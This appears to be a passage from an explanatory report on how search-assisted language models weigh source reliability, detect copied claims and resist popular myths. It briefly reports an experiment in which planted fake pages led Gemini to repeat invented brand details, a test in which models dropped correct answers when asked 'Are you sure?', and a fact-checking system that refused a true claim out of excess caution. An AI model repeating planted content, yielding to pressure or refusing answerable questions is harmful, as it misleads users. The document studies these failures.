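
The simplest use of reliability is to search only a short list of approved sites. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested this with 130 neurology questions, half of them factual and half about patients' cases. They asked three Perplexity models each question four times with the open web and four times with the search restricted to the sites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals (aan.com and neurology.org). Two neurologists rated the answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which model or search had produced them.

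| Model | Correct, open web (%) | Correct, two sites only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60 | 78 |
| Sonar-Pro | 80 | 88 |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81 | 89 |

The weakest model gained the most from restricting the search, which also cut its wrong answers from 12% to about 8%. The two stronger models gave about as many wrong answers as before, so their gains came mainly from inaccurate answers becoming correct.

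When Sonar's answers cited a news site, blog or general health portal, their odds of a higher rating were half as large. For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, the type of source made no significant difference, perhaps because weak pages affected its answers less.

These are large gains for such a simple change, but the test favoured it. The researchers based the questions on the Academy's own guidelines, which appear on the two approved sites, so restricting the search both removed unreliable pages and led the models to the documents that contained the answers. A user with an ordinary question doesn't know in advance which sites will answer it, and a search of these two might find nothing about body heat.

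Masanneck and colleagues reply that they had paraphrased some of the questions, and that OpenEvidence, a service that searches only medical literature, did about as well as the restricted models. But OpenEvidence got 82% right, closer to the two stronger Perplexity models' scores on the open web. This suggests that professional sources in general helped less than having the right two sites, though OpenEvidence may also use a weaker model. As a better test, the researchers propose asking the same questions with the search restricted to European neurology guidelines.

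## What can reliability ranking not fix?

Reliability ranking depends on reliable sources being right about the question. For some popular misconceptions these sources are wrong, and their high scores then give the misconception more weight.

### Myths in reliable sources

The body heat myth has an official source. Vreeman and Carroll trace the figure of "40 to 45 percent of body heat" to the 1970 edition of the US Army's survival manual, FM 21-76, which gives it as a reason to cover the head. A version still online adds that people lose "even more" from an unprotected neck, wrists and ankles, which, read literally, leaves less than a fifth of heat loss for the rest of the body. But an army has good reason to know how to keep soldiers warm, and most ranking methods would score its manual highly.

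Academic journals pass on myths too. One is that German scientists in the 1890s misplaced a decimal point and recorded ten times the true amount of iron in spinach, and that nobody noticed until the 1930s. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, describes how the Norwegian researcher Ole Bjørn Rekdal showed that this is a legend. The story's citations don't lead back to any such studies, and the names of the German scientists change from one version to the next. According to Science Norway's *Junk science and urban legends in academic journals*, the criminologist Mike Sutton had looked for the original source in 2010 and found no documentation for the story.

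Spinach is not an especially good source of iron, so the academics who repeated the story were right about that but wrong about how the myth began. Even Science Norway's article traces the belief to a German analysis from the 1890s, although according to The Scholarly Kitchen that origin can't be substantiated.

Repetition in journals can make a guess look like an established fact. *Scientific telephone* (Drotos, Larson and McMullin, 2024) traced an estimate of the share of the world covered by lichens to a 1987 publication that had no peer review and offered no evidence. The paper found the figure 37 times in popular media and in 76 academic articles, which other works had cited 4,125 times in total. Some writers changed the number or its context. A ranking method that rewards citations or agreement would score this estimate highly.

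An error can also pass from Wikipedia into the press and back. In 2009, someone added the wrong release year, 1991 instead of 1989, to Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W digital watch. The BBC repeated 1991 in a 2011 article. Because the BBC is usually reliable, its article made the mistake hard to remove, even though primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989. Editors restored the right year only after KSNV, a local American television station, covered the case in 2019 and gave them a source to cite. Until then, a search could have found two generally reliable sources that agreed on the wrong year, even though one had taken it from the other.

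### When one reliable page repeats the myth

In the earlier weighted vote, eight pages with a reliability of 0.55 repeated the body heat myth and two with a reliability of 0.9 corrected it, which gave the correct answer a probability of 94%. Now suppose one of the two reliable pages repeats the myth, as the Army manual does. The table shows the result, first with the eight weak pages counted separately and then with them counted as one because they copied one another.

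| Weak pages | Total weight for myth | Total weight for correct answer | Probability of myth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate pages | 3.80 | 2.20 | 83 |
| Eight copies, counted as one | 2.40 | 2.20 | 55 |

The two reliable pages cancel each other out, so the weak ones decide the vote. Counting the copies as one page removes most of the myth's lead, but the myth stays ahead if that one page is even slightly more accurate than chance.

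The system might also find that the reliable page took its figure from the same source as the weak ones. All nine myth pages would then count as one source, and the result would depend on that source's reliability. The two answers would tie if its reliability was 0.9, and the correct answer would have a probability of 88% if it was 0.55. A respected publisher that copies a claim without checking it adds no evidence, so its own reliability score shouldn't count.

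### How to detect copying

Teachers suspect cheating when two students give the same wrong answers on a multiple-choice test. Matching right answers are little evidence of it, because both students may have known them. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) proposed using the same reasoning to identify which websites copy from others.

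Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, turn it into a calculation. Let A₁ and A₂ be the accuracy of two sources, and n the number of possible wrong answers to each question. If the sources work independently, the chances that they agree are:

same true answer = A₁ × A₂

same false answer = (1 − A₁) × (1 − A₂) / n

If the second source copies a share c of its answers from the first, the chances become:

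same true answer = c × A₁ + (1 − c) × A₁ × A₂

same false answer = c × (1 − A₁) + (1 − c) × (1 − A₁) × (1 − A₂) / n

Suppose both sources are 80% accurate, there are ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers.

| Shared answer | Chance if independent (%) | Chance if one copies (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 64.0 | 76.8 | 1.2 |
| False | 0.4 | 16.1 | 40 |

A few shared mistakes are strong evidence that one source copied another, because each one multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while each shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.2.

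The system then reduces the copier's vote instead of deleting it, because a copier may have checked some answers or added its own. It keeps this share of each source's weight:

independent share = (1 − c × probability of copying source 1) × (1 − c × probability of copying source 2) × …

The product covers the sources that the system has already counted. If eight pages are certain to have copied from one another and c is 0.8, the first counts fully, the second counts as 0.2 of a page, the third as 0.04, and so on. Together they count as 1.25 pages. In the body heat vote, this would give the myth a probability of 56%, almost the same as if the eight pages counted as one.

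As in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, the system repeats its estimates until they settle, but here they also cover who copied from whom.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Correct author lists (%) |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71 |
| Weighted by accuracy | 79 |
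| Discounted for copying | 83 |
| Both | 87 |
| Both, with credit for similar answers | 89 |

Discounting copies helped more than weighting shops by accuracy. A simple vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most got just 58% right, so being copied often seems to be poor evidence that a shop is accurate.

Books suit this method because shops list many of the same titles, but fewer than 1% of the 385,000 pairs of shops had ten or more books in common. Two websites that mention body heat may share no other claim, which leaves the system almost nothing to compare.

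### When separate writers make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that independent sources spread their mistakes evenly across the possible wrong answers. Popular myths break this assumption because most people who are wrong give the same wrong answer. Suppose 60% of writers believe the body heat myth. Two writers who have never read each other's work will both repeat it 36% of the time. If one copies 80% of claims from the other, that rises to 55%. The shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds that one copied the other by only 1.5, rather than 40.

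A system that still used the factor of 40 would mistake many independent writers for copiers. This would help here by accident, because it would reduce the number of votes for the myth. But nothing in the system marks the myth as false. If the myth wins the early votes, the system will treat repeating it as a true answer and correcting it as a rare mistake. It would then classify two fact-checking sites that correct the same ten myths as copiers and reduce their votes.

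Dong and colleagues recognise that a source with many copies can win the first vote, after which it and its copiers seem to share only true answers. They therefore look for copying before that vote. This should help when one page has many copies, but less when thousands of writers learned a myth from their parents or teachers. Those writers didn't copy one another's pages, but their errors have a common cause, so agreement among eight of them is weaker evidence than agreement among eight people who each measured heat loss.

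Real copying can also be hard to spot. Berti-Equille and colleagues note that a site can look independent because it copies only some of the material, rewords it, or fails to copy later updates. Conversely, two sources may agree on a set of political questions because they share a political outlook, without either influencing the other. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that several sites may copy from the same source, or through a chain of others. It also notes that looking for shared mistakes doesn't work when the original source is good.

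The correction to the body heat myth also spread by repetition, and it is an example of that last problem. The 10% figure is roughly right, so the pages that give it share no mistake that would reveal the copying. A system would probably count those pages as independent and reach the correct answer with more confidence than the evidence justifies.

### A site's score and a single claim

Most ratings apply to a whole site or publication, which can contain both true and false claims. In 2005, the magazine *New Scientist* printed a letter from David Bellamy, a well-known British botanist, which claimed that 555 of 625 monitored glaciers were growing. Science Norway reports that Bellamy's source was an untrustworthy website that put the figure at 55% and credited it to a nonexistent article in *Science*. Bellamy apparently typed "555" instead of "55%" because he didn't press the shift key. A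 system that rates only the publication would give this letter the same score as the magazine's own reporting.

A source that scores well in one subject may also be unreliable in another. Berti-Equille and colleagues describe specialist sources that are accurate in their own field but copy from one another outside it. Scoring single claims would avoid this problem, but the tests of ReliableRAG showed that language models are worse at judging single statements than whole documents.

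Many sites have no reliability rating, so a system has to choose how to weight them. NewsGuard rates news outlets, so it may well have no rating for a small city's website or a physiologist's personal page. If the system gives unrated pages a reliability of 0.5, their weight is zero and it ignores the physiologist's page. If it gives them 0.7, eight unrated pages that repeat a myth have a total weight of 6.78, which is more than the 6.59 total for three corrections from sources with a reliability of 0.9.

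Scores based on past accuracy can also lag behind the evidence. When experts change their minds, the first good source to report the new finding disagrees with all the others, so a method that scores sources by agreement would lower its score just when it had become the most accurate. Berti-Equille and colleagues note that a slow but independent source can also look like a copier because it publishes the same updates later. Someone who searched only official sources about body heat before the *BMJ* article appeared in 2008 could easily have found the Army's figure and no correction.

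Restricting a search to trusted sources can remove the only page that answers the question. *The Lancet* reinforced the spinach legend in 1971, according to The Scholarly Kitchen, while Sutton's correction appeared in the *Internet Journal of Criminology*. A list of approved medical journals would include *The Lancet* but probably not the criminology journal. A system that kept only the most prominent news organisations might have kept the BBC's date for the Casio watch and dropped the local station's correction. If a restricted search finds nothing, the model must rely on its prior, which may be the myth.

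### Who should rate the sources?

The main argument for outside ratings is that they don't depend on what the model has learned. A person can investigate who runs a site and whether it corrects its mistakes. An outside organisation can also publish its criteria, which makes its scores much easier for the rated sites to challenge than a developer's private ranking formula.

Critics reply that raters can favour outlets that share their politics. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, demanded documents from NewsGuard. *Rating Site Sues Trump Admin Over Probe of Alleged Suppression* (Lucas, 2026) describes the probe as an investigation into alleged efforts to blacklist conservative news outlets. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, claiming that the government disagreed with its judgments and was trying to censor it for them.

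The FTC had already rejected NewsGuard's claim that the demand was retaliation for its opinions. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group that represents NewsGuard, also objects to a condition the FTC placed on the merger of the advertising companies Omnicom and IPG. The condition bars the merged company from using news ratings to decide where to buy ads.

The FTC later withdrew its demand for documents. NewsGuard's lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that a judge refused to issue a preliminary injunction because the company hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges questioned its lawyer about that harm.

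R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* argues that the FTC was using its powers to punish speech it disliked. Even if that is right, it doesn't refute the charge of bias, because the law also protects biased opinions. The courts are considering what the government may do to a company that rates news outlets, not whether its ratings are accurate.

Comparing raters is more useful here. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of ratings have different biases, but they cite Hause Lin and colleagues, who found broad agreement among sets that rated the same sites. If NewsGuard's scores mostly reflected its staff's politics, organisations with other staff and methods should often disagree with it. For their own experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues used a composite from Lin's work, the first principal component, which is the single scale that captures the most variation in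 the separate ratings. A composite like this reduces the effect of any one rater's bias, and a system that uses it doesn't depend on one company.

The broad agreement among raters makes it unlikely that one company's bias explains most of the ratings, but raters with similar training and assumptions can share a bias, just as web pages can share a misconception. Lower average scores for conservative outlets, for example, could mean that raters dislike their politics or that those outlets publish more false claims. Researchers could separate these explanations by having people with different politics check randomly chosen claims from each outlet without knowing the source.

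The choice of rater may matter little for many everyday myths. For example, conservative and liberal raters would probably both trust the US Army's advice on keeping warm.

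## What else can a system do with the pages it finds?

Without scoring any source, a system can change what it searches for, how it reads the pages, and whether it answers at all. Many of these methods look for a conflict between two pages, or between a page and the model's memory, and try to resolve it. If the model and all the pages share a misconception, there is no conflict to find. Only methods that search again can help then, because the system needs a page it doesn't have yet.

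Researchers have mostly tested these methods on planted errors and ordinary facts. The 2026 test that comes closest to using real misconceptions uses claims that fact-checkers had examined, such as one about whether Donald Trump made vaccines voluntary.

### Searching for the refutation

The slant of a question can change a model's answer even without a search. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) reports that accuracy varies strongly with the stance of the prompt. To limit this effect, a system can remove the assumption from the question before searching, so that "why do we lose most of our heat through the head" becomes "share of body heat lost through the head". It can then also search for the opposite view, such as "body heat head myth", and give the model both sets of pages.

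Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, measured the effect of slanted searches in HerO, a fact-checking system. HerO has a model write an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim, then searches for passages that resemble the article. For 500 real claims, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or weighed both sides. The supporting and refuting searches had an overlap of 0.42, so if each returned ten passages, they would share about six.

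The final verdicts hardly changed. Compared with the standard system, the supporting articles raised the share of claims judged true by 4 percentage points, and the refuting articles changed no category's share by more than 0.8 points. Changes to individual verdicts could have cancelled out in these totals. All the searches used the same prepared collection of evidence, whereas on the web the slant of a query may determine whether a correction turns up. Bakke and Heggelund didn't test a system that combines the two sets of passages.

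Searching for a refutation can help even when the model has learned the myth and most pages repeat it, because a single good correction reveals the conflict. How useful the search is depends on how often people write refutations. Suppose that 90% of famous false beliefs have a page calling them a myth, compared with 10% of famous true ones. Finding such a page multiplies the odds that the belief is false by 9, and finding none divides them by 9. For minor beliefs, suppose the figures are 20% and 5%. Finding a refutation then multiplies the odds by 4, but finding none lowers them by only 16%. Failing to find a refutation of an obscure folk remedy is therefore very weak evidence that the remedy works.

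Some refutations are also fake. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* describes how Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, invented a brand, Xarumei. Gemini and Google's AI Mode didn't treat the brand as real at first. After Ahrefs published fake sources, both repeated invented details about its founder and workshop in Portland. One particularly effective source was a Medium article written as an investigation, which began by debunking some obvious fabrications. The false article in Shah and Ozgur's invented worlds had a similar style.

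### Using fact-checkers' methods and articles

*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) turns the published guidelines of AFP Fact Check, a news agency's fact-checking service, into instructions for a model. The instructions cover how to word searches, check whether sources are independent, and resolve conflicts between sources. The paper's system, SkillCheck, chooses the relevant instructions at each step, from searching to reaching a verdict.

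The instructions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.8% to 74.8% on 491 real claims with a prepared collection of evidence. Using them only during the search raised it by three points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.1% on 199 newer claims, for which it searched the open web. That search excluded pages published after each claim appeared, so the model generally couldn't look up a fact-checker's verdict.

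The instructions can also make a model too cautious. One true claim was that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in cities. The system without instructions found estimates of 53–54% and accepted the claim, while SkillCheck required a figure for the exact year and answered that there was not enough evidence.

Finding the evidence is a large part of the difficulty. Chen and colleagues cite results of 54.2% to 72.8% for systems that find their own evidence and more than 81.6% for systems given evidence that people selected.

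An index of fact-checks could close some of that gap. Many fact-checkers label their articles in a shared format called ClaimReview, which records the claim and the verdict so that software can collect them. A system searches the index for the user's claim, checks that the claim it finds means the same thing, and gives the article to the model. Because the index excludes the web pages that repeat the myth, it can help even when the model and most pages share an error, provided a fact-checker has corrected it. In DeVerna and colleagues' test, GPT-4o did very well when it received summaries of the right fact-checks.

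Matching claims is risky because embeddings barely separate a claim from its denial. If a user asks whether hats make a difference in the cold, the system might match the question to a fact-check of the claim that they make no difference. If it then applied the verdict "false" to the user's question, it would wrongly answer that hats make no difference.

The other limit is coverage, because fact-checkers may never have examined whether garlic helps with toothache, and an index in one language misses corrections in others. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that a chatbot had found the only debunking of some conspiracy theories, which was in Turkish, and summarised it in English.

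### Comparing the pages with the model's memory

Astute RAG, a method from Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, treats the model's memory as one more document:

1. The model writes a passage about the question from memory, or nothing if it has no reliable information.
2. The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or search.
3. The model groups passages that agree and sets aside irrelevant ones.
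4. It proposes an answer for each group, compares their reliability and chooses one.

In a test of about 1,000 questions, each with ten passages from Google, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 54.5% correctly from memory, 55.5% with ordinary retrieval and 61.7% with Astute RAG.

Most of that gain came from resolving conflicts. On 19.2% of the questions, either memory or ordinary retrieval gave the right answer, but not both. Ordinary retrieval was right in 52.6% of these cases, while Astute RAG was right in about 80%. The difference contributes about 5.3 points to overall accuracy:

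0.192 × (0.80 − 0.526) ≈ 0.053

The gain over ordinary retrieval was 6.2 points. Part of that gain came from questions that both memory and ordinary retrieval got wrong. This doesn't show that the method can correct a shared myth, because the two wrong answers may have been different and the retrieved passages may have contained part of the truth.

If the model's memory and most pages repeat the same myth, the method groups them together. It then treats their agreement as evidence for the myth, which could make the model more confident in it.

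In a harsher test, the researchers gave Claude only unhelpful passages. With ordinary retrieval, Claude scored more than 50 points lower than it did from memory alone, while with Astute RAG it scored nearly as well as from memory. Astute RAG is therefore good protection only if the model has learned the right answer rather than the myth.

### Reading each page separately

When a model reads all its pages together, it can overlook a single correction among many pages that repeat a myth. MADAM-RAG, from Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, has a separate copy of the model read each page:

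1. Each copy answers the question from its own page.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation.
3. Each reader receives the joint answer and can keep or change its own.
4. The aggregator writes a new joint answer, and the process continues until no reader changes its answer, for up to three rounds.

The table shows accuracy on FaithEval, a set of questions whose documents contradict each other but which have only one right answer.

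| Model | No documents (%) | All documents together (%) | Astute RAG (%) | MADAM-RAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 27.3 | 37.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.4 | 38.5 | 44.6 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |

MADAM-RAG did best with all three models, but the false documents were made by replacing the right answer in real documents with a wrong one. Such a document gives the model reading it few reasons to defend the wrong answer. Pages that repeat a myth often do give reasons, such as the number of blood vessels in the scalp, so a debate about a myth may be harder to settle.

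The gains were smaller on the team's own test, which mixes false and irrelevant documents with questions that can have several right answers. MADAM-RAG beat ordinary retrieval by 2 to 6 points, with a best score of 34.4%. In another experiment, the researchers added up to three false documents to two true ones, and accuracy fell by 46% for both ordinary retrieval and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but remained the highest.

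Reading pages separately helps bring a lone correction into the discussion, even when most pages repeat the myth. But the readers and the aggregator are copies of one model, so if that model has learned the myth, their agreement adds little evidence. The method also takes more computation: ten pages and three rounds require up to 33 model calls instead of one.

### Asking again

Caulfield recommends giving a chatbot a "second whack" at a question. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, he suggests entering the claim first and then asking for the evidence for and against it. He ran more than a thousand tests on Google's AI Mode, graded them with his own software, and found that almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average. He describes grading such tests by deciding in advance what evidence a good answer should include, then comparing each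 response with a reference answer. This method is sensible, but he gives no figures for the improvement.

The software developer Simon Willison summarises one of Caulfield's examples in a 2025 blog post. AI Mode usually identified a photo supposedly showing a woman named Shirley Slade as fake, but it sometimes accepted the photo as real. These wrong answers accurately summarised false pages. When Caulfield asked for the evidence for and against the photo being real, AI Mode identified it as fake.

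Caulfield has also built this kind of follow-up into a long prompt for Claude, which he describes in *How structuring AI-assisted search as a "narrated exploration" got better answers*. When the user asks for "another round", Claude looks for one source that conflicts with the majority view, one that supports it and one that gives a completely different answer, then reports what has changed. If one side's evidence stays good and easy to find while the other's gets scarcer and worse, that is a reason to stop searching.

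In one case, the first round of searching made it seem nearly certain that the snow in the film *The Wizard of Oz* was asbestos, but the second found evidence that it may have been crushed gypsum. A follow-up search like this can help when sources share an error because it targets pages that contradict the first answer.

Expressing doubt without asking for evidence can make answers worse. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 maths and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer in two separate tests. The table shows the number of correct answers.

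| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 right answers and corrected only six wrong ones, so a second answer isn't necessarily better than the first. This doesn't contradict Caulfield's results, because the models couldn't search.

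Longer reasoning can help a model notice a contradiction or plan a better search, but it adds no evidence if the model keeps using the same pages. GPT-5 cited better sources in its thinking mode, but this may be because it used that mode for different claims. *SoK* (2026), a review of systems that search repeatedly, warns that a false claim in an early step can shape later searches and become more entrenched. For example, if the first round concludes that most body heat leaves through the head, the system may next search for the reasons. Asking the model to check its own work relies on the same fallible judgement.

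### Reporting disagreement or declining to answer

If a system can't resolve a conflict, it can decline to answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and declining scores zero. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − k × (1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). If k is 1, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If k is 4, as it might be for a medical question, it should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. It would then decline many questions it could answer correctly two times out of three.

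Declining to answer can make a system much less useful. In Bakke and Heggelund's study, the small Llama model without documents answered "not enough evidence" for 235 of 500 claims, while the standard system with retrieval did so for only 12.

The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of p. When the model's prior and most pages agree on a myth, the system may estimate that it is 95% likely to be right and answer with the myth. Declining therefore helps least in this case and most when the evidence visibly conflicts.

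Reporting that the pages disagree has a smaller downside because the user still gets an answer. If one page in ten corrects the myth, a good report would mention the correction. Models often fail to do this, and in Liu and colleagues' test, detailed instructions to point out conflicts made almost no difference.

Reporting that sources disagree can also suggest a real dispute where there isn't one, as when chatbots described Russian propaganda as part of "conflicting reports". Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that a caveat late in an answer is better than none, but doubted that it helps much if readers must first scroll through repeated disinformation. For a well-understood myth, the answer should begin with the correction and then explain why other pages disagree.

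### The body heat question, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a user asks why we lose most of our heat through the head, and the model has learned this myth.

1. **Rewrite the question.** The system identifies the assumption and writes a neutral query about the head's share of heat loss.
2. **Search both ways.** The original and neutral queries return seven pages that repeat the myth, including Lake Jackson's. A search for "body heat head myth" adds the Cleveland Clinic's article and the *BMJ* article. A fact-check index returns nothing.
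3. **Read each page separately.** Seven copies of the model answer "most" and two answer "about 10%".
4. **Add the model's memory.** The memory passage supports the myth, which now leads by eight to two. A simple count would choose the myth.
5. **Compare the evidence.** The *BMJ* article explains how the myth probably began, while the seven pages cite no measurements. But the two corrections share a figure and may count as only one source.
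6. **Search again.** The system looks for measurements on both sides. It finds the cold-water experiment described earlier, which supports the correction. For the myth, it finds only the Army manual, which gives a figure without a measurement.
7. **Answer.** The system begins by correcting the assumption. It then explains the exception for a bare head on a well-covered body, and mentions that many pages repeat the myth.

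The search for a refutation makes the biggest difference here. Without it, all seven pages match the model's memory, and reading them separately only produces the same wrong answer seven times. The later search for measurements might still find the experiment, but only if the system keeps looking when all its evidence supports the same answer.

The same steps would be less useful for the claim that garlic helps with toothache. If the search for a refutation finds nothing and most pages recommend garlic, the system has no correction to compare with them. It could still detect that none of the pages cites a trial, and tell the user that it found many recommendations but no good evidence that the remedy works.
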